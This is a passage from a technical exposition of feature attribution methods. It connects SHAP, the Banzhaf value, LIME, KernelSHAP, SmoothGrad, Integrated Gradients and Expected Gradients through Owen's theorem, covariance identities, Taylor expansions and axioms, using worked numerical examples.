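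This is the average change in output when feature $i$ joins a random coalition of the other features. In the example, $V = p_1p_2p_3$, so the derivative with respect to $p_1$ is $p_2p_3$.

Owen's theorem concerns the diagonal, where every feature has the same probability $t$ of being present:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial V}{\partial p_i}(t, \dots, t)\,dt.$$

To see why, suppose each feature arrives at a time drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Every order of arrival is equally likely, so the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in output when it arrives. If it arrives at time $t$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $t$, independently of the rest. The average change at time $t$ is therefore the derivative at $(t,\dots,t)$, and averaging over arrival times gives the integral. In the example, the derivative on the diagonal is $t^2$, so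 each feature's Shapley value is $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac13$.

### A covariance identity for masks

Stein's lemma turns an average derivative into a covariance, and masks allow the same step with less work. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability $t$. Then $z_i - t$ equals $1-t$ with probability $t$, and $-t$ with probability $1-t$, so

$$\mathrm{cov}(z_i, v(z)) = \mathbb{E}[(z_i - t)\,v(z)] = t(1-t)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(z \text{ with } z_i = 1) - v(z \text{ with } z_i = 0)\bigr].$$

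The expectation on the right is the partial derivative of $V$, and $t(1-t)$ is the variance of $z_i$, which corresponds to $\sigma^2$ in Stein's lemma. In the example, $\mathrm{cov}(z_1, z_1z_2z_3) = t^3 - t\cdot t^3 = t^3(1-t)$, and dividing by $t(1-t)$ gives $t^2$ again.

The identity holds for every coalition game. Its proof does not use integration by parts, so the identity also applies to discontinuous models, such as decision trees.

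The regression half of the 2021 proof carries over unchanged, because it works for any noise with an invertible covariance matrix. Here that matrix is $t(1-t)I$. Suppose one draws masks with probability $t$, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear function by unweighted least squares. With enough samples, the coefficient of feature $i$ converges to

$$w_i(t) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z_i, v(z))}{t(1-t)} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \phi_i = \int_0^1 w_i(t)\,dt.$$

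The first equation shows that a linear fit to perturbed outputs equals an average derivative, which is the counterpart of the result Agarwal and colleagues proved for normal noise. The second expresses SHAP as the average of these fits over $t$. Fits at small $t$ measure what a feature adds when almost all other features are absent, and fits at large $t$ measure what it adds when almost all of them are present.

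These equations are older than the 2021 paper. Marichal and Mathonet derived them in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) for cooperative games in which each player can have a different probability of joining. They showed that each coefficient of the best linear approximation to the game can be written as a covariance, a derivative of the multilinear extension or an expected marginal contribution. They also wrote each player's Shapley value as the average of that player's coefficient over all values of a joining probability shared by every player.

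Their results also cover interactions between features. In the best approximation that includes products of two features, the coefficient of $z_iz_j$ equals the mixed second derivative of $V$.

### The Banzhaf value and LIME for images

At $t = \tfrac12$ every coalition is equally likely, and the coefficient $w_i(\tfrac12)$ is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power. It is the average of a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other features. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, obtained it by differentiating the multilinear extension at the midpoint of the cube. Marichal and Mathonet report that Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of pseudo-Boolean functions; applications to game theory*, reached it through regression, finding that the best unweighted linear approximation to a game has the Banzhaf values as its coefficients.

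In the example, each feature has a Banzhaf value of $\tfrac14$. These three values add up to $\tfrac34$, but the output changes by 1, so the Banzhaf value does not satisfy completeness.

Marichal and Mathonet show that both values are averages over unknown probabilities that the features are present. Averaging over one probability shared by all features gives the Shapley value, while averaging over a separate, independent probability for each feature gives the Banzhaf value. For the first feature in the example, the shared probability gives the average of $t^2$, which is $\tfrac13$, and separate probabilities give the average of $p_2p_3$, which is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac14$.

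LIME for images is close to the second of these calculations, because it keeps each patch with probability $\tfrac12$. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived the coefficients that it approaches with unlimited samples and no ridge penalty. If the kernel is also so wide that all masks have the same weight, the coefficient of patch $j$ is

$$2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[v(z) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[v(z)]\bigr).$$

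$\mathbb{E}[v(z)]$ is halfway between the averages with and without patch $j$, so this expression equals $\mathbb{E}[v(z) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[v(z) \mid z_j = 0]$, which is the Banzhaf value.

Garreau and Mardaoui apply their result to a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape is lit and spans $k$ patches, and removed patches turn black, wide-kernel LIME gives each of those patches a coefficient of about $1/2^{k-1}$. For three patches this is $\tfrac14$, as in the example. SHAP would give each patch $1/k$. With ten patches, each gets about 0.002 from LIME and 0.1 from SHAP, though both methods rank the ten equally. Runs of LIME with 1,000 samples on a handwritten digit matched the predicted coefficients.

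On images, LIME's default kernel behaves much like an infinitely wide one. Garreau and Mardaoui describe it as a function of the cosine distance between masks, with width 0.25, which gives an image with half its patches missing a weight of about 0.5. Tan and colleagues get a weight close to zero at the same width because their formula uses the number of missing patches as the squared distance. Their explanation of LIME's instability therefore does not apply to the cosine kernel.

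Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs had about 60 patches on average. With 60 patches, each additional missing patch in a typical mask lowers the cosine weight by roughly 5 per cent. This has nearly the same effect as keeping each patch with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, so the large-sample coefficients should be close to Banzhaf values.

### Why SHAP and SmoothGrad differ

For $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, SmoothGrad gives the first feature $\mathbb{E}[a_2a_3] = 1$ and, by symmetry, gives the other two 1 as well. The noise width $\sigma$ has no effect because the noise is independent across features. C-LIME also gives each feature 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each feature $\tfrac13$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) showed that Integrated Gradients agrees with baseline SHAP on multilinear functions.

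Rescaling by the distance from the baseline does not remove the difference, because that distance is 1 for every feature. The two methods therefore differ for some models, even if one chooses $\sigma$ to suit the function.

The two methods also depend on different parts of the model. Baseline SHAP uses $f$ only at the eight points where each feature is at its input or baseline value, whereas SmoothGrad averages over a continuous region. If a smooth, very narrow bump of height 1 centred on $(1,0,0)$ is added to $f$, the first feature alone produces an output of 1, and the SHAP values change from $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ to $(\tfrac23, \tfrac16, \tfrac16)$. SmoothGrad hardly changes, even though the gradients on the bump are steep. By Stein's lemma, their average is the covariance between the noise and the bump's value at the noisy input, divided by $\sigma^2$, and this covariance shrinks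 to zero as the bump narrows.

SHAP therefore has a gradient-based counterpart, which uses the gradient of $V$ with respect to the probabilities of presence. Estimating this gradient requires only the model's outputs on masked inputs, not the gradient of $f$ with respect to the input values, which SmoothGrad averages.

### How KernelSHAP needs only one regression

Fitting one linear function to a pool of masks, with a new $t$ drawn for each mask, gives a different and wrong answer from averaging separate fits over $t$. In the example, the pooled fit assigns 0.3 to each feature instead of $\tfrac13$. Features are included independently at each fixed $t$, but pooling makes their inclusion correlated, because a large $t$ makes all features more likely to be present together.

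KernelSHAP corrects for this with its weights. Writing $|z|$ for the number of features present, one can rewrite the weight that Lundberg and Lee gave as

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{d}\int_0^1 \frac{t^{|z|}(1-t)^{d-|z|}}{t(1-t)}\,dt.$$

The numerator is the probability of drawing mask $z$ at a given $t$, and the denominator is the variance from the covariance identity. The integral diverges for the empty and full coalitions, which gives the two constraints $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

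The covariance identity also shows why the solution is the Shapley value. Let $r(z) = v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_j\phi_jz_j$ be the error of the fit. At the constrained minimum, the derivative of the weighted squared error with respect to $\phi_i$ must be the same for every feature. Otherwise one could reduce the error by moving a little credit from one feature to another, which leaves the sum unchanged. Up to a constant factor, that derivative is

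$$\int_0^1 \frac{\mathbb{E}_t[z_i\,r(z)]}{t(1-t)}\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{\mathrm{cov}_t(z_i, r(z))}{t(1-t)}\,dt + \int_0^1 \frac{\mathbb{E}_t[r(z)]}{1-t}\,dt,$$

where the subscript $t$ indicates masks drawn with probability $t$. The last integral does not depend on $i$, so the integral of the covariance must also be the same for every feature. By the covariance identity and Owen's theorem, it equals the Shapley value of $r$, which is the Shapley value of $v$ minus $\phi_i$. The regression coefficients can therefore differ from the Shapley values only by a constant shared by all features. Both sets of numbers have the same sum, so the constant is zero.

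Marichal and Mathonet trace this kind of constrained regression to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988, nearly thirty years before SHAP.

In the example, a fit without the constraint on the sum would give every feature zero, because it would use only the six coalitions other than the empty and the full one, which all have output 0. Some descriptions of KernelSHAP omit the constraint. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), for example, presents LIME and KernelSHAP as the same weighted regression, differing only in the weights. Recovering the Shapley values from that formula requires measuring outputs relative to $v(\varnothing)$ and replacing the infinite weight on the full coalition with a very large finite one.

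The result depends on the weights as well as the constraint. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the least-squares prenucleolus, which keeps the constraint but weights all coalitions equally. By the argument above with $t$ fixed at $\tfrac12$, it equals the Banzhaf value plus the same constant for every feature.

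If we add a fourth feature that the model ignores, the Banzhaf values are $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, 0)$. The constraint spreads the missing $\tfrac14$ evenly, which gives $(\tfrac5{16}, \tfrac5{16}, \tfrac5{16}, \tfrac1{16})$, so the unused feature gets credit. KernelSHAP gives $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0)$.

### When absent features take values from the data

SHAP can replace the single baseline with values for the absent features drawn either from their marginal distribution, regardless of the present features, or from their conditional distribution given the present features. Owen's theorem, the covariance identity, the average over linear fits and the KernelSHAP regression apply to any coalition game, so they hold with either distribution.

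These results hold even when the features in the data are correlated, because they require independence of the masks, which the user of the method draws, and not of the features.

Suppose the three features in the example are always equal to one another in the data, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input is still $(1,1,1)$. With marginal sampling, where absent features take their values together from one random data point, the average output is $\tfrac12$ unless all three features are present, when it is 1. With conditional sampling, a single present feature reveals the other two, so the output is 1 unless all three are absent, when it averages $\tfrac12$. The linear fits are

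$$w_i(t) = \tfrac12t^2 \ \text{(marginal)}, \qquad w_i(t) = \tfrac12(1-t)^2 \ \text{(conditional)}.$$

Both integrate to a SHAP value of $\tfrac16$ per feature, and both give a Banzhaf value of $\tfrac18$. However, in the marginal game a feature matters mainly when the others are present, and in the conditional game mainly when they are absent, a difference that is lost in the average over $t$.

The linear fits also work with random replacement values. In the large-sample limit, one draw per mask is enough if it comes from the right distribution, because the extra noise is uncorrelated with the mask. Drawing from that distribution is hard for the conditional version. If the model of the data is wrong, the procedure converges to the Shapley values of a different game.

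The argument that SHAP depends on only eight points holds only for the baseline game. With sampled replacements, SHAP uses the model at many more points but still does not equal SmoothGrad. In the example with equal features, SmoothGrad remains at 1 per feature because it does not use the data distribution.

### Estimators that use the diagonal integral

Owen's theorem replaces a sum over coalitions with an integral over one variable, but the exact integrand still involves every coalition. In *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, Okhrati and Lipani (2020) proposed Owen sampling, which estimates the integral from random masks. The method takes $Q+1$ evenly spaced values of $t$ from 0 to 1, draws a few masks at each value (two in their experiments), and averages the change in output from adding each feature. A second version also uses the complement of every mask, which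 is a valid draw for $1-t$. On two data sets, they report that their estimates had lower variance than those from an established method that samples random orders of the features.

The printed algorithm needs two corrections. It sums $Q+1$ grid points but divides by $Q$. For the three-feature product with $Q = 10$, this gives an expected value of 0.385 instead of 0.333, even if the rest of the calculation is exact. It also draws a mask entry for the feature under study and then adds that feature's value again, which doubles the value whenever the mask already includes the feature.

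Dividing by $Q+1$ reduces the first error but still gives 0.35, because weighting all grid points equally gives the two endpoints too much influence. Drawing $t$ uniformly at random removes this bias. Liu and colleagues cite other unbiased variants, which divide either the interval or the coalition sizes into strata and sample from each.

Their own estimator, from 2026, uses Simpson's rule, a standard formula for numerical integration, with 11 values of $t$ for up to 20 features and 21 values for more than 20. Simpson's rule is exact for polynomials up to degree three. The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$, so with four or fewer features the only error comes from sampling. No sampling is necessary at $t = 0$, where the only possible coalition of the other features is the empty one, or at $t = 1$, where it is the complete one.

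Liu and colleagues sample five coalitions per feature, capped when there are few features. They take more samples at values of $t$ near $\tfrac12$, where the variance $t(1-t)$ is largest. Independent draws at a given $t$ would mostly produce coalitions of about $td$ features, so the method samples coalition sizes more evenly and reweights the results to compensate.

They tested it on three data sets, the largest with 121 features, and report results competitive with existing methods, with much less computation than exact calculation. With 121 features, the default budget allows at most about 46 coalitions at any one value of $t$, but the other 120 features can form coalitions of 121 different sizes, so most sizes go unsampled at that value. Their game also differs from the one in most uses of SHAP. Its $v(S)$ is a model's predictive accuracy with the features in $S$, so the Shapley values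 divide up accuracy over a data set instead of explaining a single prediction.

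## Proofs that connect Integrated Gradients with perturbations and with SHAP

Integrated Gradients also exactly matches a perturbation-based method if one first averages the model's output over noisy inputs. Its link with SHAP is weaker. The two methods agree for one class of functions and differ by a calculable amount for many smooth functions outside it. They converge if SHAP adds each feature in many small steps instead of all at once.

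The running example is again $f = x_1x_2^2$, which is the volume of a box with height $x_1$ and a square base of side $x_2$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ and baseline SHAP gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Below, $\delta_i = x_i - x'_i$ is the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input, and $c(\alpha) = x' + \alpha\delta$ is a point on the line between them.

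### Replacing the gradients with linear fits

Fitting a linear function to the model's outputs at points on the line cannot replace using gradients, because all the features vary together. On the line, $w\cdot c(\alpha) = w\cdot x' + \alpha\,w\cdot\delta$, so the fit depends on the coefficients only through $w\cdot\delta$. In the example, the outputs are $\alpha^3$ and the least-squares slope is 0.9. The coefficients $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 0.9)$ fit equally well, as does any other pair with the same sum.

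The perturbations therefore have to leave the line. At each $\alpha$, suppose one draws inputs from $\mathcal{N}(c(\alpha), \sigma^2I)$ and runs C-LIME on them. Its coefficients $w(\alpha)$ converge to the gradient of the smoothed model $f_\sigma$ at $c(\alpha)$. Averaging them along the line and multiplying by the distances gives

$$\delta_i\int_0^1 w_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \delta_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_\sigma(c(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \mathrm{IG}_i(f_\sigma),$$

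which is Integrated Gradients for the smoothed model. In the example, $w(\alpha) = (\alpha^2+\sigma^2,\ 2\alpha^2)$, so the result is $(\tfrac13+\sigma^2,\ \tfrac23)$. These numbers add up to $1+\sigma^2$, the change in $f_\sigma$ from baseline to input, whereas $f$ itself changes by 1.

The identity holds for any model with bounded output, including decision trees. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, note that ordinary Integrated Gradients assigns zero to every feature when the output is piecewise constant. For a step from 0 to 1 at $x = 0.5$, with baseline 0 and input 1, the output changes by 1, but ordinary Integrated Gradients gives 0, while the smoothed version with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives more than 0.999999. If $f$ is Lipschitz, the 2021 theorem applies at every point of the line, so one can average SmoothGrad there instead of C-LIME.

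A single regression is enough if it includes a constraint, much as in KernelSHAP. Without the constraint, fitting all the noisy points along the line together gives coefficients of about $(0.283, 0.617)$ in the example when $\sigma$ is small. Their difference is correct, but their sum of 0.9 is wrong. Perpendicular to the line, the points vary only because of the noise, so the fit recovers the average gradient in those directions. Along the line, the points also vary with $\alpha$, and the fit gets the component in that direction wrong. Requiring $w\cdot\delta = f_\sigma(x) - f_\sigma(x')$ corrects it. With enough samples, the constrained coefficients multiplied by $\delta_i$ then equal $\mathrm{IG}_i(f_\sigma)$ exactly.

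The main drawback is the number of queries. An unpenalised linear fit at one point of the line needs at least $d+1$ model outputs, while a neural network's software computes all $d$ derivatives there in one backward pass. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) proposes GEEX, another method that produces gradient-like explanations from queries alone and satisfies completeness. With enough queries, GEEX approached the best score of methods with access to gradients on three public data sets. The paper acknowledges that GEEX needs many queries and suggests dividing up the feature space to reduce the number.

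### How each method divides a Taylor term

For the comparison with SHAP, it helps to break the function into simple pieces. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the model in a Taylor series around the baseline. Each term has the form

$$I = C\,\delta_1^{k_1}\delta_2^{k_2}\cdots\delta_d^{k_d},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Let $K$ be the sum of the exponents and $s$ the number of features whose exponent is above zero. Both methods are additive, so the attributions for $f$ are the sums of the attributions for its terms.

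On the line, every $\delta_j$ in the term becomes $\alpha\delta_j$. Integrated Gradients therefore gives feature $i$

$$\int_0^1 k_i\,\alpha^{K-1}\,I\,d\alpha = \frac{k_i}{K}\,I.$$

In baseline SHAP, the term is zero until all $s$ of its features are present. Whichever of them arrives last gets all of $I$, and each is equally likely to be last, so each one's share is $I/s$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i - \mathrm{SHAP}_i = \sum_{\text{terms with } k_i > 0}\Bigl(\frac{k_i}{K} - \frac1s\Bigr) I.$$

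The example in the box has a single term, with exponents 1 and 2. Integrated Gradients divides this term between the two features in the ratio 1 to 2 and SHAP divides it equally, so their attributions for each feature differ by $\tfrac16$.

Deng and colleagues also prove that the sum of all terms involving the same set of two or more features equals that set's Harsanyi dividend, a game-theoretic measure of what a coalition produces beyond what its smaller coalitions contribute. SHAP depends on the terms only through these sums, so squaring $x_2$ does not affect it.

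A term contributes nothing to the difference if it involves only one feature or if all its features have the same exponent. Every first- and second-order term meets one of these conditions, because it is a multiple of $\delta_i$, $\delta_i^2$ or $\delta_i\delta_j$. The methods therefore agree up to second order in the distance from the baseline, and the disagreement starts with

$$\mathrm{IG}_i - \mathrm{SHAP}_i \approx \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j\ne i}\delta_i\delta_j\left(\delta_i\,\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_i^2\,\partial x_j} - \delta_j\,\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j^2}\right),$$

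with the derivatives taken at the baseline. Halving the distance reduces this difference by a factor of eight, whereas the attributions themselves usually shrink by about half. For a baseline close to the input, it hardly matters which method one uses. However, the usual baselines, such as a black image, tend to be far away.

### When the two methods agree for every baseline

Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree for every input and baseline if and only if $f$ is the sum of an additive function and a multilinear one. An additive function is a sum of functions of one feature each, and a multilinear function is a polynomial in which no feature has an exponent above 1. One such sum is $e^{x_1} + x_2^5 + x_1x_2x_3$.

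One of their examples is a firm's spending on a foreign good, which is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Both methods attribute about 8.6 of this increase to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. Multiplying the gradients at the final values by the changes would give 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, more than the actual increase.

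Their proof of the "only if" direction yields an exact difference formula that requires no Taylor series. With two features, the line from baseline to input cuts a rectangle into two triangles. If $A$ is the integral of $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ over the triangle above the line and $B$ the integral over the triangle below it, then

$$\mathrm{IG}_2 - \mathrm{SHAP}_2 = \tfrac12(A - B).$$

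For the box, the mixed derivative is $2x_2$, which gives $A = \tfrac23$, $B = \tfrac13$ and a difference of $\tfrac16$ between the two methods. If the methods agree for every rectangle, the two integrals must always match. Sun and Sundararajan show that the mixed derivative must then be constant, and they extend the argument to more features by varying two at a time.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP can agree at every input for one baseline and still disagree for another. For $x_1^2x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, they agree at every input because the exponents are equal. With baseline $(1,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, Integrated Gradients gives about $(1.17, 2.83)$ and SHAP gives $(1.5, 2.5)$.

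Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, prove equality for functions that are the sum of an additive function and products of two features. Sun and Sundararajan's theorem already covers that class and also allows products of three or more features.

### Networks with ReLU units

The Taylor argument assumes that the series around the baseline converges to $f$ at the input and everywhere in between. A ReLU network has kinks, so this assumption can fail. For example, $f = \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$ and all its derivatives are zero at the baseline used in the box, so its Taylor series there is zero everywhere. Yet the output rises from 0 at that baseline to 2 at the box's input. Integrated Gradients divides this increase between $x_1$ and $x_2$ as $(\tfrac23, \tfrac43)$, and SHAP divides it as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$.

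Deng and colleagues suggest studying networks with softplus units instead. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which presents an earlier version of the framework, makes the same suggestion. Softplus is the smooth function $\ln(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$, which approaches $\max(0,z)$ as $\beta$ grows. But its Taylor series around $z_0$ converges only within a distance of $\sqrt{z_0^2 + \pi^2/\beta^2}$. In the example, $z$ goes from $-1$ to $2$, a distance of 3. The series converges at the input when $\beta = 1$ but not when $\beta = 2$, so it stops converging there well before $\beta$ is large enough for softplus to resemble a ReLU.

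The triangle formula works better with kinks. A ReLU's mixed derivative is zero except along the kink, where it is concentrated like the spike that is the derivative of a step. In the example, the part of the kink above the line from baseline to input contributes $\tfrac13$ and the part below it $\tfrac23$. Half the difference is $-\tfrac16$, which matches $\tfrac43 - \tfrac32$.

One can also compute both attributions for the softplus network and then let $\beta$ grow. SHAP values depend only on the network's outputs, so they converge to those of the ReLU network. Integrated Gradients attributions also converge to those of the ReLU network if the line crosses kinks only at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses a similar approximation in a proof, replacing layers with smooth ones whose gradients converge to those of the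 original layers away from the kinks.

Integrated Gradients can differ from its softplus version and from SHAP when the line runs along a kink, as it does for $\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Software usually sets the derivative at a kink to 0, so Integrated Gradients gives $(0, 0)$. The softplus version gives $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ for every $\beta$, and so does SHAP. All three satisfy completeness, because the output is 0 at both ends and each pair of attributions sums to 0.

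### Integrated Gradients as a limit of SHAP

SHAP moves each feature from its baseline value to its input value in one jump. Suppose instead that the box's height and side each grow in $m$ equal steps, and each step is a separate player in the coalition game. After $k_1$ steps of height and $k_2$ steps of side, the volume is $k_1k_2^2/m^3$. A feature's share is the sum of the Shapley values of its steps.

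Multiplying out the volume gives $m^3$ products, each worth $1/m^3$. In $m^2$ of them, one height step meets the same side step twice, so only two players are involved and the height gets half. In the other $m^2(m-1)$, a height step meets two different side steps and gets a third. The height's share is therefore

$$\frac{1}{m^3}\Bigl(\frac{m^2}{2} + \frac{m^2(m-1)}{3}\Bigr) = \frac13 + \frac{1}{6m}.$$

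With $m = 1$ this equals SHAP's $\tfrac12$. With ten steps it is 0.35, and as $m$ grows it approaches the $\tfrac13$ of Integrated Gradients. Sun and Sundararajan explain why the same happens for other sufficiently regular functions. Adding the steps in random order traces a random walk on a grid from baseline to input, and with many small steps nearly all such walks stay close to the straight line between the two.

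The term $1/(6m)$ has the same origin as the $\sigma^2$ in the Gaussian-smoothed result. If each step is present with probability $t$, the fraction of side steps taken varies randomly around $t$ with variance $t(1-t)/m$, which averages $1/(6m)$ over $t$. By Owen's theorem, SHAP with $m$ steps is exactly Integrated Gradients for a model smoothed by this random inclusion of steps. Ordinary SHAP is the case $m = 1$, where the noise is largest and each feature jumps between its baseline and input values.

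The limit goes back to Aumann and Shapley, who in 1974 extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each of negligible size. Stiller and colleagues use it for neural operators, which map one function to another, such as the current temperature field to the field an hour later. These models accept a grid of any resolution, but a finer grid means more players for SHAP. Stiller and colleagues prove that for smooth models the Shapley values approach an Aumann–Shapley value as the players are subdivided. In a test on the Burgers equation, a standard model of fluid flow, estimated Shapley values came closer to the limit their method predicted when the grid grew from 32 to 128 points. The theorem excludes ReLU networks, but they report that the method also worked well for those in experiments.

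In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) start from Integrated Gradients and try to approach SHAP. They fill in a random coalition of features, use the result as a baseline, run Integrated Gradients from there to the full input, and average over coalitions. For the box, this gives $(\tfrac5{12}, \tfrac7{12})$ with unlimited samples, halfway between the Integrated Gradients and SHAP values. For $x_1 + x_2$, it gives $\tfrac34$ to each feature, although each contributes 1. They say they want only relative contributions, but the box shows that the ratio can also be wrong.

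### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients replaces the single baseline with an average over many, usually drawn from the data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Because this is an average over both $x'$ and $\alpha$, one can draw a new baseline and a new point on the line for every gradient. The method is also called GradientSHAP, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a path method that averages over baselines.

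GradientSHAP estimates Expected Gradients, which in general differ from SHAP values. Expected Gradients average Integrated Gradients over a set of baselines, and averaging baseline SHAP over the same set gives SHAP with marginal sampling. The difference between the two averages is therefore the average of the differences between Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP at each baseline. The two averages are equal for every set of baselines if $f$ is a sum of additive and multilinear functions. For other functions, they are equal only if the differences at the individual baselines average to zero.

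For $f = x_1x_2^2$ and a single baseline, the Integrated Gradients attribution to $x_1$ minus the SHAP attribution is exactly $-\delta_1\delta_2^2/6$, where $\delta_i$ is the input minus the baseline in $x_i$. Suppose the input is $(1,1)$ and the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ are equally likely. Then $\delta_1$ is $1$ for the first baseline and $-1$ for the second, so the differences cancel when averaged, and both methods give the attributions $(0, 1)$.

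Ward and colleagues expect the methods to agree more closely when baselines are spread uniformly and independently, though they think exact cancellation is rare. The example in the box is consistent with this. For baselines spread uniformly over the unit square, marginal SHAP gives about $(0.333, 0.500)$ and Expected Gradients about $(0.306, 0.528)$. The difference per feature is $\tfrac1{36}$, compared with $\tfrac16$ for the baseline $(0,0)$. Part of this reduction occurs because the baselines are nearer to the input.

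Expected Gradients with baselines from the data does not estimate conditional SHAP, and it fails on decision trees, as Integrated Gradients does. Ward and colleagues recommend Generalized Integrated Gradients for such models. It follows the same straight line as Integrated Gradients and, wherever the model's output jumps, divides the jump among the features using Shapley values calculated from the outputs on either side.

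### What the axioms can settle

For a smooth model, Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP both compute attributions along paths from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients uses one straight path, while baseline SHAP averages over $d!$ paths made of segments parallel to the axes, one path for each order of the $d$ features.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that, under certain axioms, a feature's attribution along a given path must be the integral of the model's partial derivative with respect to that feature times the feature's own movement. One axiom requires the attribution to depend on the model only through that product at each point of the path. This assumes much of the conclusion, but few people would object to it, and the dispute is about which path to take.

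Axioms cannot settle that question without becoming controversial. Sun and Sundararajan show that five of them leave only one method for sums of additive and multilinear functions:

- a feature that the model ignores gets zero
- the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions
- relabelling the features changes nothing
- if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never earns it a negative attribution
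- the units and zero points of the features do not matter

Outside that class, Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP both satisfy all five and still disagree.

The cost-sharing literature, which Sun and Sundararajan review, separates the two methods by adding further axioms. One axiom requires each person's share to be proportional to the amount they demand when the cost depends only on total demand. Suppose two people buy 1 and 3 litres of the same liquid, and the cost is the cube of the total, which is 64. Under Integrated Gradients, they pay 16 and 48, or 16 a litre each. Under SHAP, they pay 19 and 45, so the first person pays 19 a litre and the second pays 15.

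Unlike Integrated Gradients, SHAP does not depend on how a feature is recorded. If the model of the box takes the area of the base $u = x_2^2$ instead of the side, the function becomes $x_1u$ and the Integrated Gradients result changes from $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. SHAP gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ both times. In cost sharing, no method that satisfies additivity, scale invariance and the rule about ignored features can have both this property and proportional shares, because the Aumann–Shapley method is the only method that satisfies those three axioms and gives proportional shares, and it depends on how a feature is recorded.

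SHAP also satisfies monotonicity, but Integrated Gradients does not. Monotonicity requires that, if the output never falls when a feature increases, raising that feature further above its baseline never lowers its attribution. Integrated Gradients violates this for $f = x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, with $f = 0$ at the baseline $(0,0)$ and $x_2 = 1$ at the input. When the input value of $x_1$ rises from 1 to 3, its attribution falls from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac3{16}$ under Integrated Gradients but rises from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac38$ under SHAP.

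Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, zero attribution for ignored features, and equal attributions for models with identical outputs. They relied on Friedman's theorem about cost sharing. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that the theorem does not carry over directly, because it deals with cost functions that never fall as demand rises, while a network's output can fall as a feature rises. The theorem also covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

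Twice the Integrated Gradients attribution minus the SHAP attribution is a counterexample, because it satisfies all four conditions but is not an average of attributions along monotone paths. For $f = x_1x_2^4$ with the usual baseline and input, it gives $x_1$ an attribution of $2\cdot\tfrac15 - \tfrac12 = -0.1$. Between baseline and input the output never falls as $x_1$ rises, so no monotone path, or average of such paths, can give a negative number. A uniqueness theorem therefore needs at least one more condition, such as the fourth in the list above. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* gives four sets of axioms that each single out Integrated Gradients. These results help users who accept the axioms, but anyone who wants attributions that do not depend on how a feature is recorded has to reject at least one axiom in each set.

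### Paths and baselines that suit the data

Another way to choose a path is to prefer one that stays close to the training data, because a model's outputs far from that data can be arbitrary. Ward and colleagues argue that the straight line usually stays closer to the data than SHAP's paths do, because changing one feature at a time creates unusual combinations of values when features are correlated.

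They tested this with 600 points in two clusters along the diagonal of a plane, using SHAP and Generalized Integrated Gradients to explain a tree-based classifier's predictions at 20 points on the diagonal. At first, both methods gave the two features about equal credit. The next tests added points spread uniformly over the plane to the training data but kept the original 600 as baselines. With 200 added points, SHAP rated the first feature as much as six times as important as the second, while the attributions from Generalized Integrated Gradients changed relatively little.

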